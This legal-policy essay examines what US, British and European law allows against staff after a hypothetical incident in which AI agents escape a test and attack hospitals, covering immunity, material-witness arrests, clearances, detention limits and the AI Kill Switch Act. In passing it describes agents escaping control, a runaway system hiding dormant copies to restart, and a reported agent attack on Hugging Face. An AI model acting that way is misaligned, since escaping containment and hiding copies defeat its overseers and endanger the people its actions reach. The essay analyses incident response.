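It can be very hard for prosecutors to prove that their evidence doesn't derive from testimony given under immunity. Oliver North, a White House aide in the Iran-Contra affair, testified on television in 1987 after Congress gave him immunity. A jury later convicted him of three crimes, but an appeals court set the convictions aside because his testimony might have influenced the witnesses against him. If a Senate committee gave all 12 project leaders immunity in the first month, it would learn a great deal but might make all of them impossible to prosecute. Prosecutors can reduce this risk by sealing a dated copy of their evidence before the testimony begins.

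A judge can jail a witness who still refuses to answer after receiving immunity, even if she hasn't been charged with anything. The judge may hold her until she testifies, the proceeding or the grand jury's term ends, or 18 months pass, whichever comes first. Chelsea Manning, a former army intelligence analyst, spent most of a year in jail in 2019 and 2020 for refusing to testify to a grand jury about WikiLeaks. Eighteen months is probably the longest that American law could confine an uncharged citizen in the hospital case.

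One of the 12 is a Canadian engineer who built the test environment and has a ticket home. If her evidence matters to a criminal proceeding and a subpoena may not secure it, a judge can have her arrested as a material witness. She has a right to release on bail conditions. If she cannot meet them, the judge may not detain her when a recorded deposition would adequately secure her testimony, unless holding her is necessary to prevent a failure of justice. Prosecutors must report every two weeks on any witness held for more than ten days and explain why the witness should stay in custody.

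These limits depend on what officials tell the judge. In 2003 FBI agents arrested Abdullah al-Kidd, an American citizen, at an airport as he was about to fly to Saudi Arabia to study. They had told the judge he held a one-way first-class ticket, but it was a return ticket in economy. He spent 16 days in custody and more than a year under supervision, and prosecutors never called him to testify. He argued that officials had wanted to hold him as a suspect, not as a witness. In *Ashcroft v. al-Kidd* (2011), the Supreme Court ruled that an arrest under a valid warrant is constitutional if the facts objectively justify it, whatever the officials' motive.

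The Canadian engineer also faces a risk that her American colleagues do not, because immigration rules let officials stop foreign nationals from leaving the country if they are needed for an official investigation, or if an enemy could use their technical knowledge against American defences. She could ask for a hearing within 15 days. The government used a very similar power against Qian Xuesen. If the company dismisses her, she may also lose her visa, and one agency could then try to deport her while another was stopping her from leaving.

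A laboratory in Singapore has offered the project head, an American, a job. The State Department would struggle to stop her from taking it. In *Kent v. Dulles* (1958), the Supreme Court held that Congress had not authorised the department to refuse the artist Rockwell Kent a passport because of his alleged Communist beliefs, and described travel as part of the liberty that the Constitution protects. But in *Haig v. Agee* (1981), it allowed the department to revoke the passport of Philip Agee, a former CIA officer who was exposing American agents abroad. The department had found that his activities abroad were seriously damaging national security, and had offered him a prompt hearing after the revocation. The project head's case would be comparable only if officials could show that she would do similar harm in Singapore. If the grand jury needs her later, a court can order her to return and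 testify because she is an American.

Three of the 12 have security clearances because the company also does defence work. The agency that granted them can suspend them immediately. In *Greene v. McElroy* (1959), the Supreme Court sided with William Greene, an aeronautical engineer who had lost his clearance and his job because of statements by people he could not question. The court found that neither Congress nor the president had authorised such a procedure. President Eisenhower then ordered better hearings for contractors' staff. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the court held that nobody has a right to a clearance, and that the board which reviews federal dismissals could not review the merits of a decision to refuse one. The three would therefore have a chance to reply but little hope of an independent judgement on the merits. Losing a clearance would keep them from government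 secrets but would not affect their access to the company's own models.

### The first year

If the manager who dismissed the warning also altered the logs afterwards, prosecutors can charge him with obstruction. Under the Bail Reform Act of 1984, the judge must choose the least restrictive conditions that will reasonably ensure that he returns to court and does not endanger others. These conditions may include surrendering his passport, staying at home or keeping away from certain computers.

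A judge can detain a defendant before trial only in certain kinds of case, or where there is a serious risk of flight or obstruction. The eligible charges include intentionally damaging a computer in a way that threatens public health, but not recklessly causing such damage. In *United States v. Salerno* (1987), the Supreme Court upheld detention for dangerousness partly because the law applied to people charged with serious crimes and required clear and convincing evidence at a hearing. These safeguards failed to protect Wen Ho Lee, who was detained for nine months.

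No American agency licenses AI engineers, so none can issue an exclusion order like the one that barred David Geisen from nuclear work. An order against a named executive can come close. In 2023 the Federal Trade Commission finalised an order against James Cory Rellas, the chief executive of Drizly, an online alcohol seller whose poor security had exposed the data of about 2.5 million customers. If he takes a senior role at another company that collects data on more than 25,000 people, he must make sure it has a security programme. The commission could seek a similar order against the head of the hospital project if she had taken part in deceiving customers about testing. Such an order would be harder to obtain against an engineer who had only made a mistake.

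A judge can also restrict a convicted person's work during probation or supervised release, if the job is directly related to the crime and the restriction is necessary to protect the public. A judge might therefore bar the manager who altered the logs from AI testing for a time, but the other 399 staff would face no such restriction.

### Why confinement without charge would probably fail

Officials might want to confine all 12 project leaders to their homes without charge while the agents are still loose. The Non-Detention Act of 1971 forbids the federal government to detain a citizen unless an act of Congress allows it. Congress passed it while repealing a 1950 law allowing the detention of suspected spies and saboteurs in an emergency, and many members were thinking of the wartime internment of Japanese Americans. In *Hamdi v. Rumsfeld* (2004), the Supreme Court allowed the detention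 of an American captured in Afghanistan because Congress had authorised force against those responsible for the 11 September attacks. Congress has passed nothing similar for AI accidents.

Congress could pass a new law, but it would have to satisfy the Constitution's guarantee of due process, which protects foreigners in the country as well as citizens. The Supreme Court held in Hamdi's case that even a suspected enemy fighter must be told why the government is holding him and have a fair chance to dispute it before a neutral decision-maker. It also ruled in *Foucha v. Louisiana* (1992) that a state could not keep a man who was no longer mentally ill in a psychiatric hospital because he might be dangerous. A general fear that 12 engineers might cause another accident would be an even weaker reason to detain them.

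The Constitution also bans bills of attainder, laws that punish particular people without a trial. In 1943 Congress cut off the pay of three federal employees it considered subversive, and the Supreme Court struck the measure down in *United States v. Lovett* (1946). A law confining the 12 by name would probably fail for the same reason. Describing them as "everyone who led the hospital project" would hardly help, because the description could fit nobody else. Congress may name a person in a law that does not punish, as it did when it took control of Richard Nixon's presidential papers, but judges would very likely see months of house arrest as punishment.

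Quarantine is a counterexample, since it lets authorities confine people who have done nothing wrong. US federal officials may hold a person they reasonably believe to be infected with one of a short list of diseases, if she may carry it across state lines. British officials quarantined Henry Bedson for a similar reason. The justification ends when the danger of infection ends. In 2014 a judge in Maine refused to confine Kaci Hickox, a nurse who had treated Ebola patients, because she had no symptoms and could not infect anyone. An AI engineer does not spread agents by being near people, and confining her because of what she knows would have no comparable end point.

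### Where Europe draws the line

Thirty of the 400 work in the company's London office. British police could arrest one of them on reasonable suspicion of an offence and hold her for up to 96 hours before charge, with a magistrate's approval after the first 36. Without reasonable suspicion, the government could deprive her of liberty only on another ground listed in Article 5 of the European Convention on Human Rights, such as a conviction or the prevention of infectious disease. Expertise in a dangerous system is not a listed ground. States have more freedom to restrict a person's movement without depriving her of liberty.

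The leading case concerned Michele Guzzardi, a suspected Mafia member whom Italy sent to live on part of a small island for 16 months. He could walk around during the day, but he had to report to the authorities twice daily and had almost no company. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 1980 that restricting someone's movement differs only in degree from depriving them of liberty, and that Italy had deprived Guzzardi of his liberty. Judges must consider the length and type of a measure and its effects on the person's life.

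British judges had to apply this to control orders, which ministers began using against terrorism suspects in 2005. The orders could impose curfews and electronic tags on people whom no court had convicted. The rulings show how much depended on details beyond the number of hours:

| Case | Daily curfew | Other circumstances | Deprivation of liberty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guzzardi, Italy, 1980 | 9 hours | Confined to 2.5 square kilometres of an island | Yes |
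| JJ and others, Britain, 2007 | 18 hours | One-bedroom flats, with approval needed for most visitors | Yes |
| E, Britain, 2007 | 12 hours | Lived at home with his family | No |
| AP, Britain, 2010 | 16 hours | Sent to live about 150 miles from his family | Yes |
| De Tommaso, Italy, 2017 | 8 hours | Lived at home and could meet people during the day | No |

Italy still lost the De Tommaso case, because its law was too vague about which behaviour could lead to such restrictions. A rule that let officials impose a curfew on any AI engineer they considered dangerous would have the same fault. Britain has not ratified the part of the convention that guarantees freedom of movement, but it would still have to respect Article 5 and the engineer's right to private and family life.

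Britain replaced control orders in 2011 with terrorism prevention and investigation measures. These can restrict where a person lives and travels and whom she contacts, for up to five years in total. The home secretary must reasonably believe that the person has been involved in terrorism-related activity, and normally needs a judge's permission first. The British definition of terrorism includes serious disruption of an electronic system, so the attack on the hospitals might meet that part of it. But the attack must also have been meant to influence a government or intimidate the public, and to advance a political, religious, racial or ideological cause, and the 12 were running a test.

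Ministers could use the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which allows emergency regulations when an event threatens serious harm, including disruption of health services. The regulations can restrict movement and last up to 30 days. They would be useful for closing a data centre to everybody. Regulations confining particular staff to their homes would still have to comply with Article 5 of the European Convention on Human Rights.

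### Needing the people under investigation

By the first evening, someone has to find out how the agents communicate, which passwords they took and where they might have left copies. The Canadian engineer probably knows more about this than anyone else. If the company suspends her, she loses access to the logs. If prosecutors call her a suspect, her lawyer will tell her to say nothing. The hospitals might lose her help for days if she is arrested.

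The engineer's knowledge matters less for the first emergency measures. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) distinguishes containing a runaway system from removing it. Containment means cutting off its data centres, networks and power, which technicians can do without having seen the model. Removal can be much harder, because a system that resists control might leave dormant copies on other devices and restart when the power returns. The hospitals could disconnect their networks on Monday without the engineer's help, but would want her opinion before reconnecting them on Friday.

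A court could order an AI laboratory to help, but probably could not make an engineer there do the work. The Supreme Court has allowed judges to require reasonable technical assistance from a telephone company that was not under suspicion. In 2016 a judge ordered Apple to write software to unlock a dead gunman's phone. Apple objected, and the government dropped the case after finding another way into the phone, so no higher court decided how far this power goes. Forcing an engineer to work would be harder because the Constitution forbids involuntary servitude, American courts do not normally force employees to carry out their contracts, and she could resign.

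Investigators therefore need to make it safe for her to cooperate without giving her control of the evidence. They can copy the logs and the model before she touches anything, then let her work on a separate copy with an outside specialist beside her. The FBI failed to take this precaution with Bruce Ivins's flask. Prosecutors can also agree in writing not to use her statements directly against her. This is quicker than formal immunity, but it usually lets them follow up leads from what she says. Any injunction against running the model should exempt supervised containment work. Otherwise, an engineer who starts a copy to find its weaknesses could be in contempt.

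The conflict is smaller if investigators look beyond the 12 leaders. Some of the other 388 staff may understand the system just as well and have had no part in approving the test. A company would also need the suspects less if it kept an up-to-date list of who could shut down each system, including a deputy from another team.

### What emergency plans say about staff

Published plans for an AI emergency mostly treat staff as people who can warn the government beforehand. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) recommends that an American agency regularly interview researchers at the three to five leading developers, perhaps every month. The paper also recommends stationing auditors inside the companies and setting up a hotline whose staff can recognise an AI emergency. In one of its scenarios, worried employees do not know whom to contact or whether anyone would take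 them seriously.

For the first 48 hours after the warning signs appear, they advise the government to halt the dangerous system's development, secure its weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) and call a meeting of AI and national security experts. These steps do not include questioning or restricting staff. In the hospital case, several of the experts worth inviting to the meeting would also be under investigation. If the government later took the research into a secure national laboratory, key staff might need security clearances, which would give officials a new way to exclude individuals.

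Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, would require a company to tell the government within 24 hours of discovering an incident with a publicly deployed system. An agency would help contain the incident and then look for its cause. He describes powers to obtain the company's documents and access the AI system for that inquiry. He mentions that nuclear investigators interview key staff one to one, but says little about how an AI agency would do so. The agency would learn from documents that somebody had dismissed the warning about the hospital agents, but it might not learn why they dismissed it.

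British proposals also concentrate on companies and equipment. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, recommends that ministers be able to demand information from AI companies, direct their actions in an emergency and restrict access to models, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. Computer Weekly reports that an amendment from Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, would let the government shut data centres and computer systems if AI posed a catastrophic risk. A separate bill to ban superintelligent AI would create criminal offences that could carry prison sentences, according to Pinsent Masons. Those penalties would apply to people who develop a banned system, and would not help investigators question witnesses after an accident with a lawful one.

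Under China's official guidelines, AI providers should prepare for emergencies, monitor for them, respond quickly and review their response afterwards. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) suggests that regulators also make developers commit in advance to safety measures for when a model reaches a dangerous level of ability. The proposal aims mainly to prevent a catastrophe, an approach the paper compares to writing fire-resistant building codes rather than adding fire escapes.

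These plans sensibly start with the machines, since an engineer's AI agents can keep running after she is sent home. But if a plan does not say who may question her and what protection she gets, the first official to approach her will probably be a criminal investigator, and she may refuse to talk.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

American lawmakers introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) two days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The bill would require large developers to be able to stop their models and cut off users. The secretary of homeland security could order a shutdown after a "covered incident". The company could be fined up to $2 million a day for breaking the bill's rules and up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

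The bill does not make developers generally liable for harm caused by their software, although FOX 13 Seattle's *Tech leaders, lawmakers push for 'kill switch'* (2026) says it would hold them legally responsible. The bill also creates no offence for individual employees and gives nobody the power to suspend, exclude or confine them.

The bill affects staff through one investigative power, which would let the department require testimony under oath and subpoena documents. An engineer could still refuse to incriminate herself. The bill offers no immunity, although existing law would probably let the department grant it with the attorney general's approval. The bill also does not protect employees from retaliation for reporting a problem. A separate AI whistleblower bill, which Lieu supports, has been waiting in a House committee since May 2025.

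The hospital attack might not count as a covered incident, because the bill excludes events during "red-teaming or other structured testing" and the agents escaped from a test. Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its faults, and the bill defines it as testing in a controlled environment. The government could argue that the test was no longer controlled once the agents reached a hospital. The company could reply that it was "other structured testing", which the bill does not define. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) raises the same doubt about the Hugging Face attack, and adds that the bill covers systems offered to third parties, while that attack involved a model OpenAI had not released.

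If the bill did apply, the company would have 15 days to report the incident. Staff could agree on a common account in that time, as the German scientists at Farm Hall did in two days. Zhang and colleagues note that California already requires a report within 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. After a shutdown order, the company would have to preserve the model's weights and telemetry, the technical data on what the system did. The bill does not mention the messages in which staff discussed the warning, so investigators would have to rely on the general duty to keep evidence.

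The company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the order would stay in force in the meantime. If the secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail and the company could go to a federal appeals court. Staff would have no separate right to challenge an order that stopped their work.

In late November the bill was still before the House Homeland Security Committee. Ted Lieu, its Democratic sponsor, wanted Congress to pass it before the new members arrive on 3 January. Brett Guthrie, a Republican, also supports a kill switch, according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option*. Lawmakers have set up an AI caucus that plans to look into the causes of malfunctions and advise Congress on how to respond. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, say the caucus will rely on its members'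 contacts in industry, government and intelligence. These contacts may produce quick answers, but a caucus cannot compel testimony.

### The case for new powers and the case against

According to a statement from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, no law guarantees that companies can shut down their most powerful systems. The law has a similar gap for staff, because the strongest powers to make people talk depend on a criminal investigation. If prosecutors decide in the first week that the hospital attack was an accident, they have no further use for a grand jury or a material-witness warrant. The 12 can then leave for other companies without telling anyone what went wrong. American air-crash investigators can subpoena witnesses whether or not they suspect a crime. An agency with the same power over AI incidents, and a simple way to prevent witnesses' answers from being used against them, could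 question the 12 while their memories were fresh.

Supporters of new powers could also point out that nothing now stops the project head from running the same test at another company next month. Aviation regulators can ground a pilot immediately in an emergency. The pilot then has 48 hours to challenge being grounded immediately. An independent board must rule on that challenge within five days and finish the whole appeal within 60 days. A similar rule for people who run dangerous AI tests would be much fairer than the nuclear procedure that Geisen faced. But somebody would first have to decide which tests are dangerous enough for the rule to apply and what counts as running one.

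Opponents of new powers can reply that officials have hardly used their existing powers on AI staff, so it is hard to argue that subpoenas and immunity do not work. Officials could also use new powers against people for the wrong reasons. Oppenheimer lost his clearance after opposing the hydrogen bomb, and officials might similarly question the reliability of an AI researcher who criticised the government.

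Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, makes a related argument against the AI Kill Switch Act. He said in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch' Act Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that the government was unlikely to use the Act quickly enough against a computer attack and more likely to misuse it. Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, accepts the idea of a kill switch but wants companies to control it. Thierer also thinks companies would do only what the rules required instead of competing to be safer. Rules for staff could have a similar effect if companies began choosing test supervisors for their certificates rather than their judgement.

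The compelled safety interview has the strongest case, because it would fill a gap in the law and take a few hours of the person's time without ending their career. A power to suspend people from dangerous tests could be justified if it required evidence about the individual's conduct and allowed a quick appeal. It is much harder to see what confinement would add. A court can already order all 12 people, on the first day, not to run the model, and keeping them at home would not stop copies running on someone else's computers.
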